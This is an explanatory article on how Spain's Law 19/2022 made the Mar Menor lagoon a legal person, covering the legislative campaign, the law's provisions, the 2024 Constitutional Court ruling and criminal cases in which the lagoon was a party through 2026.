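# The Mar Menor lagoon as a legal person, and its use in arguments about AI personhood

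## How the lagoon became a legal person, 2016 to 2022

The Mar Menor is a shallow saltwater lagoon on the coast of Murcia, in south-eastern Spain. In 2022 the Spanish parliament passed Law 19/2022, which made the lagoon and the land that drains into it a legal person with its own rights. No other ecosystem in Europe had that status, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Spain National Mar Menor Act of 2022*, an entry in an online register of such laws. The legal commentators Rigobello and Dueñas Castrillo (2025) also describe the law as new to both Spain and Europe.

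People who argue about the legal status of AI systems are interested in such cases, though they cite rivers more often than the lagoon. The cases appeal to them because a legislature made a legal person of something that is not human, is not an association of humans and has no mind. Whether that helps an argument about AI depends on what sort of legal person Spain created, and why.

### Legal persons and the rights of nature

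Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights or duties in law and to be a party in court. Every human being has it, and is called a natural person. A company or a foundation has it only because the law grants it, and is called an artificial legal person. Personality is a legal device that lets a company own property, sign contracts and sue, and nobody takes it to mean that the company has feelings. Legal persons do not all hold the same rights. A company, for example, cannot marry or vote.

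Rights of nature is the doctrine that ecosystems can hold legal rights for their own sake, separate from the rights of the people who use them. The American law professor Christopher Stone made the classic case for it in a 1972 article, *Should Trees Have Standing?* Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Stone observed that when a factory pollutes a stream, ordinary law lets only people with an interest in the water sue. The court weighs only their losses, and any damages go to them, with no obligation to spend the money on the stream. He wanted the stream to have a claim in its own name, the court to count the injury to the stream, and the remedy to benefit the stream. Some objected that streams cannot speak, and Stone replied that corporations and infants cannot either. Lawyers and guardians speak for them, and he argued that a court could appoint a guardian for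 a stream.

New Zealand put much of this into practice with a 2017 Act that makes the Whanganui River a legal person, with rights, duties and liabilities. The Act settled a very old claim by the river's Māori tribes against the Crown. Two people act in the river's name, one nominated by the tribes and one by the Crown. The Act also transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to the river itself and set up a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health. Teresa Vicente, the legal philosopher who led the Spanish campaign, told a Spanish parliamentary committee in March 2022 that New Zealand was the leading example of granting legal personality by statute (Congreso de los Diputados, 2022).

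### The lagoon's decline

According to the preamble to Spain's *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre*, published in the state gazette (BOE, 2022), the lagoon covers 135 km² and is 4 m deep on average and 7 m at most. La Manga, a sandbar 22 km long, separates it from the Mediterranean except at five channels.

The Mar Menor is shallow and enclosed, so it retains what runs into it. Nitrates from fertiliser and livestock on the Campo de Cartagena, the plain of intensively irrigated farmland behind the lagoon, reach it through aquifers and through *ramblas*, dry riverbeds that flood after heavy rain. This over-enrichment, called eutrophication, feeds microscopic algae that cloud the water. Plants on the lagoon bed then lose their light and die, and their decay uses up the oxygen that fish need.

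In the spring of 2016 the water turned green, and people in Murcia began to call it "green soup". Javier Sánchez Serna, a Murcian deputy of the left-wing Unidas Podemos, told the March hearing that the murk and the lack of oxygen had killed 85 per cent of the underwater vegetation. In October 2019, after torrential rain, hundreds of thousands of fish and crustaceans came to the shore and died. More fish died in August 2021, five tonnes of them between the 15th and the 25th, according to Sánchez Serna. A Socialist colleague put the total for the two episodes at almost 20 tonnes of dead fish and algae. These figures come from politicians opposed to the conservative regional government, so they should be treated with caution. But the parties agreed that the kills had happened, and even Vox, the far-right party that fought the bill, spoke of tonnes of dead fish.

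Vox disputed the cause. In the plenary debate of 5 April 2022, the party's speaker, Gestoso de Miguel, said the lagoon loses about 220 million cubic metres of water a year to evaporation and takes in 190 million from the Mediterranean, 20 million from floods and rain, 2 million from overflowing sewage works and 8 million from farm irrigation (Congreso de los Diputados, 2022). He called the irrigation inflow irrelevant and said the real problems were sewage, silt and channels that the government had let close. His figures balance, but they measure only the volume of water. Algal blooms feed on nutrients dissolved in the water, so a small inflow heavy with nitrate can do more harm than a large clean one.

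### Why campaigners wanted something new

The lagoon already had legal protection. It had been on the Ramsar list of internationally important wetlands since 1994 and belonged to Natura 2000, the European Union's network of protected sites. The region had also designated parts of it as a park, protected landscape and wildlife area. Murcia had passed a law on the lagoon in 1987, which a later regional government repealed, and then another on its recovery and protection, BOE's *Ley 3/2020, de 27 de julio* (2020). Sánchez Serna complained that the newer law still allowed 170 kg of nitrates per hectare per year around the lagoon, and that two years later the authorities had closed hardly any of the illegal irrigation.

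At the hearing, Vicente mostly listed what administrations had not done. They had not policed discharges or nitrate pollution, had produced no management plans for the protected areas until 2019, and had not restrained building on the shore or irrigation on the plain. She concluded that environmental law had failed, and that the lagoon had to become a subject with rights rather than an object of protection.

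Her evidence also fits Vox's conclusion that, if the trouble was that nobody applied the existing rules, a new rule might go unapplied as well. The best reply came from the liberal party Ciudadanos. Its deputy, named in the record as López-Bas Valero, argued in April that legal personality would let citizens go directly to court, so that the lagoon's defence would no longer depend on governments alone. This argument concerns who may enforce the law, and does not depend on whether lagoons have intrinsic value. But a new legal person may not have been necessary for this, since parliament could have let anyone sue over damage to the Mar Menor. Vox said that public actions of this kind already existed for planning and environmental matters. Vicente answered that only NGOs could bring them in environmental matters.

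### From 639,826 signatures to the gazette

The proposal began in the 2019–20 academic year at the University of Murcia, where Vicente teaches. The law faculty's legal clinic published a study in the press on whether the lagoon could have legal personality. On 30 October 2019, weeks after the first mass fish death, more than 55,000 people marched in Cartagena to demand action. The campaigners first tried the regional assembly. The town council of Los Alcázares backed a municipal initiative in July 2020, but the assembly did not take it up. That same month the campaigners turned to the national parliament through the popular legislative initiative, a procedure that lets citizens bring a bill before parliament with 500,000 signatures.

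Campaigners collected the signatures during the pandemic and handed 639,826 to the Central Electoral Board, as La Marea's *El Mar Menor ya tiene firmas de sobra para ser debatido* reported. Opponents and doubters questioned what people thought they had signed. Gestoso de Miguel recalled a table in a Murcia square where a crowd was signing to "save the Mar Menor", and a deputy of the conservative People's Party said many signatories did not fully understand the proposal. Neither was neutral, but the figure is probably a better measure of alarm about the lagoon than of support for the rights of nature.

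According to the official record, the lower house voted on 5 April 2022, by 274 to 53 with 6 abstentions, to take up the bill for debate (the *toma en consideración*). Vox cast 52 of the 53 votes against. Accounts often mistake this vote for approval of the law. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor gives 274 to 53 as the margin by which parliament approved the law in April 2022, and Spanish News Today's *Spanish MPs vote to give Mar Menor lagoon personhood and rights* presented the vote in much the same way at the time.

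The house then sent the bill to its environment committee with full legislative powers (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proposición de Ley para el reconocimiento de personalidad jurídica*, 2022), so that the committee could pass it without another plenary vote. The committee passed it on 13 July by 29 votes to 5 (Congreso de los Diputados, committee record, 2022). The large majority in April had voted for the bill before the committee amended its articles.

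The People's Party voted for the law in committee but said it was unsure how it would work. Its spokesman said the text contained "many legal uncertainties", asked whether three more committees would help a lagoon that already had several, and said that recovery would take engineering and investment.

On 21 September 2022, the Senate rejected Vox's proposed veto by 258 votes to 3. It then approved the bill by 230 to 3, with 30 abstentions (Senado, 2022). Because the Senate did not amend the text, the bill did not have to return to the lower house. The king signed it on 30 September, and it entered into force on 3 October, the day it appeared in the official gazette.

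Gestoso de Miguel of Vox compared the bill to Caligula's wish to make his horse a consul and called it a Bolshevik experiment. José Manuel Marín Gascón, also of Vox, made a more serious argument in the Senate. He said that ecosystems cannot be moral agents or subjects of rights because they cannot act reciprocally and so cannot take on duties. He added that Article 35 of the Civil Code recognises corporations, associations and foundations as legal persons, and the lagoon is none of these.

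The second point is a weak objection to a statute, since parliament can add to a list in the Civil Code by passing another law. The first is more serious, but as it stands it would also deny rights to newborn children, who have rights but no duties. A defender could answer that a child is human and will take on duties later, but then the argument depends on membership of the human species, or the prospect of agency, rather than on reciprocity.

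Supporters had two replies. Vicente recalled that women, indigenous peoples and children had each gone from being objects of law to subjects, despite protests from people who were comfortable with the old system. But these were all human beings whom the law had wronged by treating them as less, so someone who thinks that only humans matter in themselves can accept all of those reforms and still oppose personhood for the lagoon. López-Bas Valero argued more modestly that the law already treats companies, foundations and associations as subjects, with people running them, and that the lagoon would be one more case. He treated legal personality as a tool, to be judged only by whether it is useful.

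Both sides also cited foreign precedents, not always carefully. Vicente's list of recognised ecosystems included the Ganges and the Yamuna, although India's Supreme Court had suspended the ruling on those rivers in 2017. Marín Gascón pointed this out and noted that a similar measure for Lake Erie in the United States had been defeated in court. He also claimed that Colombia's recognition of the Atrato River could never fit a legal system in the continental European tradition, although Colombia's own private law belongs to that tradition.

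### What the law contains

The statute has a preamble, seven articles and a few closing provisions. The preamble bases the lagoon's rights on its "intrinsic ecological value" and on solidarity between generations. This language is ecocentric, meaning that it treats nature as worth protecting for its own sake. A few lines later, the preamble presents the same rights as a way to strengthen the rights of the people who live around the lagoon. That reason is anthropocentric, meaning that it values nature for what it does for people.

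Article 1 makes the lagoon and its basin a legal person. The basin is a sloping plain of 1,600 km², nearly twelve times the area of the lagoon, together with its watercourses, its wetlands and four groups of aquifers that can affect the lagoon's stability. It therefore includes the farms whose nitrates run into the lagoon and harm it.

Article 2 lists the lagoon's rights. The right to exist and evolve naturally requires respect for the "ecological law" that keeps the ecosystem in balance. The right to protection requires limiting, stopping or refusing permission for activities that pose a risk or do harm, with no threshold for how great the risk must be. The right to conservation requires action to preserve species and habitats, and the right to restoration requires repairing damage. The article also includes a right to maintenance but doesn't define it. Governments and "the inhabitants of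 the shore" are responsible for all of this. The People's Party had asked in March how anyone would pass the cost on to those inhabitants, and the final text contains no mechanism for doing so.

**Article 3** sets up the Tutoría del Mar Menor, or guardianship body, which consists of three committees.

| Committee | Members | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of Representatives | Thirteen: three from the central government, three from the region, seven citizens (at first the promoters of the initiative) | Proposes measures; watches over respect for the lagoon's rights |
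| Monitoring Commission (the "guardians") | One from each of eight municipalities, plus one each for business, unions, neighbourhood groups, fishing, crop farming, livestock, environmental defence, gender equality and youth | Publicises the law; monitors and reports on compliance |
| Scientific Committee | Unpaid independent experts, whom two universities and three scientific bodies propose | Advises the other two; chooses indicators of the lagoon's condition |

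Vox warned that unelected activists would control the area's whole economy. They did get a majority on the first committee, with seven of the thirteen seats. But under the article, the three committees can only propose, monitor and advise, and none of them can close a farm. Farmers and employers also have seats among the guardians, provided that the people who fill them have a record of defending the lagoon.

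Article 4 imposes criminal, civil, environmental and administrative liability for any conduct that violates the lagoon's rights, whether by a public authority, a company or an individual. It refers to existing laws for the offences and penalties and creates none of its own. Article 5 makes any act of a public administration that breaches the law invalid and open to review. Ciudadanos tried unsuccessfully to have Article 5 deleted, arguing that general administrative law already provided for such review.

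Article 6 changes the most in practice. Any natural or legal person may go to court or to a public authority to defend the ecosystem, acting in the name of the Mar Menor as "the true interested party". Stone had imagined a guardian appointed by a court, but under Article 6 a claimant needs no appointment and does not have to show a personal loss, live nearby or ask the committees first. A claimant who wins recovers the full cost of the case, including lawyers, experts and witnesses.

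The same sentence also exempts a claimant who wins from court costs and from the security that courts may demand before they order interim measures. Read literally, the exemption from security is of little use, because a court asks for security long before anyone has won. The law leaves unclear what a claimant who loses must pay, which is the risk most likely to deter people from suing.

Article 7 requires public administrations at every level to adopt preventive policies, run awareness campaigns, study the ecosystem regularly and map the risks to it. They must also immediately restrict any activity that could wipe out species or permanently alter natural cycles, and ban or limit the introduction of organisms and materials that could do lasting damage. A closing provision repeals all rules that conflict with the law but doesn't name any.

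### What the law leaves out

Everyone in this scheme has duties except the lagoon, and no article of Law 19/2022 provides for claims against it. Article 38 of the Civil Code, which both Vox and the People's Party quoted, lets legal persons own property and contract obligations, yet the law assigns the lagoon no property, not even its own water and bed. López-Bas Valero described the Mar Menor as part of the public domain, and nothing in the law changes that. The Whanganui River, by contrast, received duties, a riverbed and a fund.

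The lagoon and its committees also have no budget. The central government was paying for restoration through a separate €484 million programme running to 2026, which the lagoon did not control. The statute only partly meets Stone's third requirement, that the remedy should benefit the injured thing. A court can order a polluter to repair the damage, but the statute creates no fund to receive compensation.

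Law 19/2022 also leaves open whether the lagoon is a public or a private legal person. In Spain the difference affects which courts hear a case, how a body makes contracts and how it is held liable for harm. When Vox challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, the government's lawyer argued that the lagoon was obviously a public-law person and that its duties followed from the general law, according to the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024* (2024). No article of the law states either point. The law left the details to government regulations, and detailed rules for the three committees came only in February 2025, with BOE's *Reial decret 90/2025, d'11 de febrer* (2025).

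## The constitutional challenge and the ruling of 2024

Fifty-two Vox deputies challenged the law in the Constitutional Court on 29 December 2022, less than three months after it came into force. Fifty deputies can contest a new statute there before it has been applied. The court rejected the challenge in full on 20 November 2024, in Judgment 142/2024, by seven votes to five. The five dissenters wrote a joint opinion longer than the judgment.

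### The four grounds and the government's defence

According to the Tribunal Constitucional's summary of the challenge, the deputies argued first that the national parliament had no power to pass the law. The Constitution lets the state make "basic" environmental legislation, meaning a common minimum for the whole country that the regions can build on. Law 19/2022 covers one lagoon and its basin, in a single region that already had many rules for protecting them.

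The second ground concerned who can hold rights. Article 10.1 of the Constitution protects human dignity, Article 24.1 gives all persons the right to effective protection by the courts, and Article 45 gives everyone the right to an environment suitable for "the development of the person". The deputies argued that only human beings can hold rights, alone or in groups formed for a common purpose, because rights are inseparable from freedom, dignity, conscience, will and responsibility. On this view, a company can hold rights because it is such a group, but a lagoon cannot.

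Third, the deputies argued that the law breached legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. They called the lagoon's rights in Article 2 vague and said that the clause repealing every contrary rule left farmers and officials to guess which of the many European, national and regional rules still applied.

The fourth ground was about penalties. In Spain, the state can punish only conduct that a law has defined in advance, and some matters, including serious criminal penalties, require an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in the lower house to pass. Articles 4 and 5 attach liability and invalidity to any breach of the lagoon's rights. The deputies argued that these articles either create new offences without defining them or add nothing and only cause confusion.

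The government's lawyer replied that all legal personality is a fiction that the law grants to serve the general interest, so parliament may decide what receives it. The lawyer argued that the new status added to the existing protection without replacing any of it. The state could also rely on its powers over civil law and court procedure, the lawyer said, because it was creating a new kind of person and a new kind of lawsuit. The lawyer defended the provisions on penalties by playing down their effect, calling Article 4 "merely programmatic" and Article 5 a "rhetorical reminder" that unlawful acts are invalid.

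### National or regional power

The court dealt with the division of powers in a few paragraphs. It had accepted in earlier cases that basic environmental law need not be uniform and may apply to a single place, as the laws creating national parks do, or to species that live only in the Canary Islands. On that basis, it concluded that Law 19/2022 fell within the state's powers.

The dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from the same cases. They said the state may set minimum protections that a region can improve on, but here it had regulated the complete legal regime of a protected area wholly inside Murcia. In *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor*, the legal scholar Plaza Martín (2025) also finds that the precedents do not fit. The court's 1995 ruling treated national parks as an exception and left other protected areas to the regions, and the Canary Islands species were part of a nationwide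 list. The majority never explained how the Mar Menor differs from other threatened wetlands. This mattered in practice because deputies had already introduced a bill to make Doñana, another Spanish wetland, a legal person.

The government had offered a better argument, that only the state can create a new kind of legal person because this is a matter of civil law, but the court did not take it up.

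According to the dissenters, parliament could have declared the Mar Menor a national park, the highest protection Spanish law offers. Plaza Martín doubts this, because a national park must be an area that human activity has changed little, and the lagoon and its farmed basin do not meet that requirement.

### Article 45 and "moderate ecocentrism"

The longest part of the judgment interprets Article 45, which requires public authorities to watch over the rational use of natural resources to protect and improve the quality of life and to defend and restore the environment. It does not list the means for doing so. The majority concluded that parliament may use any legal device that serves those ends, including ones nobody had thought of when the Constitution was written in 1978.

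The majority then argued that human well-being depends on the ecosystems that sustain life. It cited the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 judgment against Switzerland over its climate policy and a 2021 decision of the German Constitutional Court on climate policy. It also interpreted "collective solidarity" in Article 45 as a duty towards future generations.

The court then compared Spain's law with foreign models. Ecuador and Bolivia give rights to nature as a whole, whereas New Zealand has given legal personality to particular ecosystems. The court said that Spain's parliament had followed the New Zealand model, moving from "the most traditional anthropocentrism" to "a moderate ecocentrism". It acknowledged that in 1995 it had called the environment "an essentially anthropocentric concept", and said it was now moderating that view.

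The ecocentrism is moderate because it exists alongside the older approach. People may still intervene in nature, and the authorities must still weigh environmental needs against social and economic ones. The dissenters complained that the majority never properly defined ecocentrism, and they have a point, since the judgment offers little more of a definition than this.

Nearly all the reasons in this part of the judgment concern people's quality of life, health and descendants. Plaza Martín reports that another legal scholar, Alenza García, found the appeal to future generations strange because it has nothing to do with ecocentrism. The majority's argument still works as constitutional law. Parliament may treat the lagoon as something to protect for its own sake, because doing so is a permissible way of looking after people. But this does not establish that the lagoon has value apart from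 people, and the court did not need to establish that.

The dissenters thought the change of view unnecessary. Article 45 protects the environment for "the development of the person", which they read as protecting nature as a means to human life. They denied that this was a licence to exploit nature. The court had said in 1982 that production must be reconciled with the protection of nature, and in 1995 that sustainable development takes future generations into account. The dissenters did not think the law's anthropocentrism had caused the lagoon's decline, and they held that parliament could use ordinary legal tools if it wanted stronger protection.

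The majority adopted the law's explanation that the existing system of protection was insufficient, without asking why it had failed. Plaza Martín and other environmental lawyers blame poor enforcement, much as Vox had in parliament. Vidal Marín (2025), in *Personalidad jurídica del Mar Menor y cambio de paradigma interpretativo*, points to Ecuador, where nature has had constitutional rights since 2008 but stopping new oil drilling in the Yasuní park still took a national referendum in 2023. This is some evidence that rights for nature are not enforced automatically, but it cannot show that they make no difference, since nobody knows what would have happened in Ecuador without them.

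The dissenters' reading of the European cases was well supported. The Strasbourg court found a breach of the right to private and family life. It did not examine the right to life, although the majority implied that it had. The German judges were protecting the freedom of future people, who would otherwise face drastic emission cuts. Neither case involved the legal personality of an ecosystem. Both support the majority's claim that people depend on nature, but not an ecocentric reading.

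The dissenters were less careful about foreign law. Ecuador's constitution celebrates the Pacha Mama, or Mother Earth, and a Bolivian law records that indigenous peoples hold her sacred. The dissenters called this an "animist" framework, remote from Spain's liberal constitution. They dismissed the majority's other examples as regional or local rules, though New Zealand's two Acts are national statutes. Vidal Marín deals with the Acts better, by pointing to the spiritual bond that the Māori tribes behind them have with the places concerned.

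The majority did not answer the objection about traditions, saying only that the technique was known abroad and spreading. Serrano de Nicolás (2025) gives a better answer in *Personalidad jurídica de la laguna del Mar Menor y derechos conexos*, arguing that the Spanish law has nothing to do with Andean constitutionalism because it grants personhood to one natural entity, not to nature itself. The drafting still leaves room for doubt, because the lagoon's rights to exist, evolve and be restored closely follow Articles 71 and 72 of Ecuador's constitution, as Vidal Marín notes.

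The dissenters also feared that if natural places could assert rights against people, someone might use those rights to stop the authorities from altering ravines or clearing reedbeds near houses. They wrote a few weeks after the catastrophic floods of October 2024 around Valencia, to which they plainly alluded, and said they could think of no worse moment for such a change. The majority did answer this concern, stating that ecocentrism does not prevent human intervention and that all constitutional interests must be weighed, but how a court would weigh them in a real case remained open.

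### A person, but not like a human being

On dignity, the majority said that parliament had given the lagoon the only thing a law can give, "a legal personality that, by nature, is different from human personality", and that recognising it took nothing away from human beings. It added that the law strengthens human dignity, because a dignified life is possible only in suitable natural surroundings. In its view, human beings can transform their environment but must not destroy it if they want to keep that dignity.

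The first half of this argument is enough to answer the objection, because if companies can be legal persons without insulting anyone's dignity, the word "person" alone does no harm. The second half is harder to support. A healthy lagoon may well improve human lives, but it doesn't follow that making the lagoon a legal person does.

Plaza Martín accepts that such a fiction need not diminish human dignity, but she criticizes the precedents the court relied on. One was its 2020 ruling on an animal protection law in La Rioja, a region in northern Spain. That law sought to improve animal welfare but did not make animals legal persons, and the court stressed in its ruling that animal welfare ranks below human dignity. The court also relied on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which contains no suggestion that giving legal personality to an ecosystem reinforces anyone's dignity.

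The dissenters said that calling the change moderate concealed the fact that the law puts a natural system on the same level as persons and lets it come into conflict with them. They argued that only persons have rights in a constitution of liberal origin, and that something can be protected without being given a person's legal status. They cited Spain's 2023 animal welfare law, which protects animals as sentient beings without making them persons. The majority answered by distinguishing legal personality from human personality. In Alenza García's view, this distinction ends up lowering the status of person that the law had given the lagoon.

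Vidal Marín raises an objection about will that the majority did not address. He argues that a right is a set of powers that its holder may choose whether to use, and an ecosystem cannot choose. Other people must choose for it, and they may pursue their own interests in the lagoon's name. The government replied that every legal person acts through organs made up of human beings. This answers the first part of the objection, since a foundation can also choose only through its trustees. Representatives may still act in their own interest, but that risk also exists for foundations and children, and it is a reason to supervise representatives.

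The dissenters also objected that the law gave the lagoon rights but no obligations. The majority did not respond to this objection, either by adopting the government's claim that duties would follow from the general law or by explaining why a legal person might need none. Vidal Marín agrees with the dissenters that legal personality normally brings both rights and obligations. Serrano de Nicolás sees less of a problem, because he thinks parliament is free to create a legal person outside the Civil Code's categories, with only the rights the statute lists and a capacity limited by its purpose.

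### Who can speak for the lagoon in court

Article 24.1 guarantees effective judicial protection to "all persons". The court had long held that this covers, in principle, everyone with the capacity to be a party to a case, including companies. The lagoon gained that capacity when it became a legal person. The objection that it could not go to court because it could not hold rights therefore depended entirely on the earlier question of whether parliament could make it a legal person.

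Public bodies enjoy this fundamental right only in exceptional cases, because its main purpose is to protect individuals against power. For example, they can claim access to the courts against judicial decisions but not against parliament. It therefore matters whether the lagoon is a public or a private legal person. The court observed that the law does not specify this and drew no conclusion.

The dissenters considered this gap a constitutional defect in its own right, arguing that a government regulation cannot settle what parliament left out. The Council of State, the government's senior legal advisory body, had made much the same point in January 2024, in an opinion that Vidal Marín quotes. It recommended amending the law before issuing detailed rules for the lagoon's committees. Parliament had not amended the law when the court ruled ten months later.

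The majority described Article 6, which lets anyone sue in the lagoon's name, as "a kind of universal general power". The comparison is with a general power of attorney, the document by which one person authorises another to act for them, but here the law grants the power to everyone. The majority added that the three committees could not be ignored, but did not say who would prevail if a citizen and the committees disagreed.

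Serrano de Nicolás rejects the comparison because nobody has chosen to grant this power. He sees Article 6 as a rule of standing for diffuse interests, which many people share and no one owns. The dispute affects whether the lagoon needs to be a person for Article 6 to work. The court treats the claimant as representing someone else, so the lagoon must be a person for there to be anyone to represent. If Serrano de Nicolás is right, a public action like those that already exist for the coast and for national parks would have worked as well. Plaza Martín cites both of those actions as reasons to doubt that Article 6 is very revolutionary.

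### What is left of the lagoon's rights

The seven judges upheld the law but said they were not ruling on whether it was timely, well drafted, suitable or likely to succeed. They described legal personality as "as suitable (or unsuitable)" as other tools might have been. The court strikes down a statute only when it is unconstitutional beyond reasonable doubt. The judges did not separately examine Article 3, on the committees, or Article 7, on the duties of public administrations, because Vox had offered no specific arguments against them.

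More surprisingly, the majority also declined to examine the vagueness of Article 2, calling this complaint "preventive or hypothetical". It said that Article 2 only declares rights, and that to decide whether someone has violated them, a court must check whether the conduct fits an existing rule in the rest of the law. The dissenters replied that a challenge of this type always concerns a law that nobody has yet applied, so the court would have to refuse every such challenge on the same ground. This is their best procedural argument, and the majority had no real answer to it.

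The dissenters used farming to illustrate the uncertainty. Murcia's 2020 law on the lagoon permits limited farming nearby, but any farming may pose some risk to the ecosystem, and Article 2 of the 2022 law calls for stopping activities that pose a risk. The dissenters asked whether farmers who were operating legally before 2022 had become liable. The majority did not discuss the example, but its approach implies that these farmers had not become liable unless they had broken some other rule.

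The court likewise read Articles 4 and 5 as pointing to existing penalties and an existing rule on invalid acts. The repealing clause restates the Civil Code rule that a later law displaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. The court said that a law may be superfluous or tautological without being unconstitutional. It therefore upheld the articles on the ground that they add nothing, which was the second half of Vox's dilemma.

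The law's preamble condemns existing environmental law as inadequate, but the court upheld the law by reading its main articles as references to that same environmental law. Plaza Martín considers this reading the key to the judgment and says that what remains of the law is almost ornamental. Alenza García compares the outcome to Lampedusa's novel *The Leopard*, where everything must change so that everything can stay the same.

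The dissenters had similarly called the law "more symbolic than normative" and closer to political publicity than to rational regulation, and they thought this made it unconstitutional. Serrano de Nicolás accepts that the law may be promotional and have little substance, but answers that parliaments always legislate according to the ideology of whoever governs. He also finds more in Articles 4 and 5 than the court did, reading them as open standards of conduct, like good faith in contract law, which judges can adapt over time to what the ecosystem needs. Judges may come to read the law this way, but Plaza Martín's reading is closer to what the court wrote.

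The dissenters' last objection was that Article 2 makes governments and the inhabitants of the shore bear the cost, whereas Spanish and European law normally make the polluter pay. They thought the new law might even have displaced the general statute on environmental liability. The majority again gave no answer, although Vox had not raised the point among its four grounds. But the court's treatment of Article 4 suggests an answer. If that article refers to existing law, it also refers to the rules that make polluters liable, and those rules still apply.

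The majority read Articles 2, 4 and 5 as restating existing rules, but it accepted that Article 6 newly allowed anyone to sue in the lagoon's name. A claimant would still have to identify a breach of some other law, though such breaches had usually been easy to find around the Mar Menor.

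## What the status has done in practice, 2023 to 2026

The first judge to apply Law 19/2022 was investigating discharges into the lagoon from ponds of hazardous mining waste at Los Blancos. Spanish criminal procedure lets a victim join a case as a private prosecutor, alongside the public one, and claim damages in the same proceedings. On 31 August 2023, Investigating Court no. 4 in Cartagena offered the Mar Menor both rights and addressed the offer to its Committee of Representatives. It also allowed three environmental groups and seven town councils to take part. *Spain criminal court case* (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2026) takes the order as evidence that the lagoon's personality is "not merely symbolic but actionable".

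The difficulty was that the committee did not yet exist.

### Who may prosecute for the lagoon

Four days later the same court issued a similar invitation in a case where the public prosecutor wanted to drop the charges. In that situation a judge can ask the direct victims whether they wish to prosecute instead, and this judge asked the lagoon, the shore municipalities and several NGOs. On 6 February 2024 the provincial court, the Audiencia Provincial de Murcia, annulled the invitation. It repeated its reasons in April in *Auto nº 146* (2024).

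The provincial court called the lagoon the only direct victim, because Law 19/2022 had made it a legal person. The Committee of Representatives could therefore have prosecuted in the lagoon's name, but nobody had shown that the committee had been formally set up, and a mention in the statute did not create it. The municipalities and NGOs had suffered no more than any other citizen, so they could use only the popular action, which lets Spanish citizens prosecute crimes that have not harmed them personally. They should have done so earlier by filing a complaint.

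The NGOs might have relied on Article 6, which lets anyone defend the lagoon in its name. The judges described that article as a "repetition or reminder" of the popular action in the criminal procedure code, with the added requirement that the claimant act for the lagoon. This reading is narrow, because the popular action belongs to Spanish citizens and concerns crimes, whereas Article 6 covers any natural or legal person and extends to claims before public authorities. The Constitutional Court later described Article 6 as a universal power to represent the lagoon, which is also hard to reconcile with that reading, although the court was not deciding who counts as a victim in a criminal case.

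In March 2024 the provincial court ordered the judge to disregard everyone who had joined the case after the invitation. That left only a prosecutor who had repeatedly asked for the case to be dropped. The lagoon had a right to prosecute when the state would not, but it lost the chance to do so because the state had not yet set up the lagoon's committee.

### The trials of 2026

Most of the criminal cases about the lagoon are part of an investigation known as Topillo. Farms on the plain pumped salty groundwater without permits, desalinated it in unauthorised plants and dumped the leftover nitrate-rich brine. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Spain criminal court case* reports 79 accused companies.

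The lagoon first had representatives at a trial in early 2026, according to Murcia Today's *The Mar Menor makes history with its own representatives in court*. An association called Amarme acted as private prosecutor against a farmer who had dumped 70,500 cubic metres of nitrate-rich water in 2015 and 2016. The farmer admitted guilt in a deal with the public prosecutor. He received a suspended sentence of one year, three months and two days, a fine of about €900 and a nine-month ban from farming, and agreed to pay €26,755 in compensation.

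Amarme, on the lagoon's side, had objected to the deal and wanted a heavier penalty. Its lawyer said the court had summoned him only an hour before the hearing, so he had to take part by video, and that the deal was unlawful without the private prosecution's consent. He planned to appeal. The conviction is the closest the lagoon has come to a victory in the criminal courts. Stone had wanted the remedy to benefit the injured stream, but the compensation in this case went to the national and regional governments, and the lagoon itself received none.

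A conviction a few months later gives a rough idea of how much the lagoon's presence had mattered. On 2 June 2026, the manager of a seed company admitted dumping about 25,346 cubic metres over roughly a decade, according to Murcia Today's *Another businessman convicted over Mar Menor pollution* (2026). The article does not indicate that anyone represented the lagoon. The manager also made a deal with the prosecutor and received the same suspended prison term, with a fine of €905. His compensation was €8,517, about 34 cents per cubic metre, compared with 38 cents in the case where Amarme took part. Two plea deals are a tiny sample and the details differ, but they give no sign that having the lagoon as a party led to a harsher result.

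Prosecutors were also winning such cases before anyone represented the lagoon in court. Alicante Today's *Second conviction for polluting Mar Menor with illegal desalination waste* describes two earlier convictions and reports that dozens more trials were planned. These prosecutions all rest on ordinary environmental crimes, since the law that made the lagoon a legal person created no offences of its own.

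The larger test began on 20 May 2026 in Cartagena, where the lagoon appeared as victim and private prosecutor. The defendant is a businessman from two agricultural companies, which investigators say discharged more than 162,000 cubic metres of nitrate-contaminated wastewater into the ground between 2015 and 2017. He faces a request for seven years in prison and €506,137 in damages. That is about €3 per cubic metre, many times what the two plea deals produced, though it is a claim and not an award. (Eco Jurisprudence Monitor places the hearing before Investigating Court no. 4, which handled the inquiry. In Spain a provincial court normally tries charges this serious.)

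Six organisations spoke for the lagoon, including Greenpeace, Amarme and the commission that had promoted the original citizens' bill, as well as the municipalities of Los Alcázares, San Javier, Cartagena and Murcia. The Committee of Representatives existed by then but is not listed among them. The court adjourned the trial indefinitely because the main environmental expert was ill, and no new date had been reported by early December.

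It is still unsettled whether those groups may act as the victim. They joined after a September 2023 order that closely resembles the one the provincial court annulled. The published ruling does not give the company's name, however, so the two orders may come from separate cases. *A Spanish Lagoon Was Granted Legal Personhood. Then What Happened?*, which Levy wrote before the May hearing, reports that a Murcia court had rejected civil organisations as the lagoon's representatives, and that the Topillo lawyers planned to take the matter to the European Court of Human Rights. Pedro Luengo of Ecologistas en Acción, another of the six organisations, told Levy that the best result of personhood was that it "could" make environmental crimes easier to prosecute. More than four years after the law was passed, this remains only a possibility.

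### The committees

In February 2025, the government issued Royal Decree 90/2025, which contains the rules for the lagoon's three committees. The representatives' committee began work that May, more than two and a half years after the law came into force.

Some lawyers think the decree exceeded the law it was supposed to implement, an objection raised in *La constitucionalidad del mar menor como persona jurídica* (2025). Parliament had not followed the Council of State's advice to amend the law first, so the more the decree settled about the committees, the more open it was to this objection. But without a decree, the lagoon had no committee to answer a summons.

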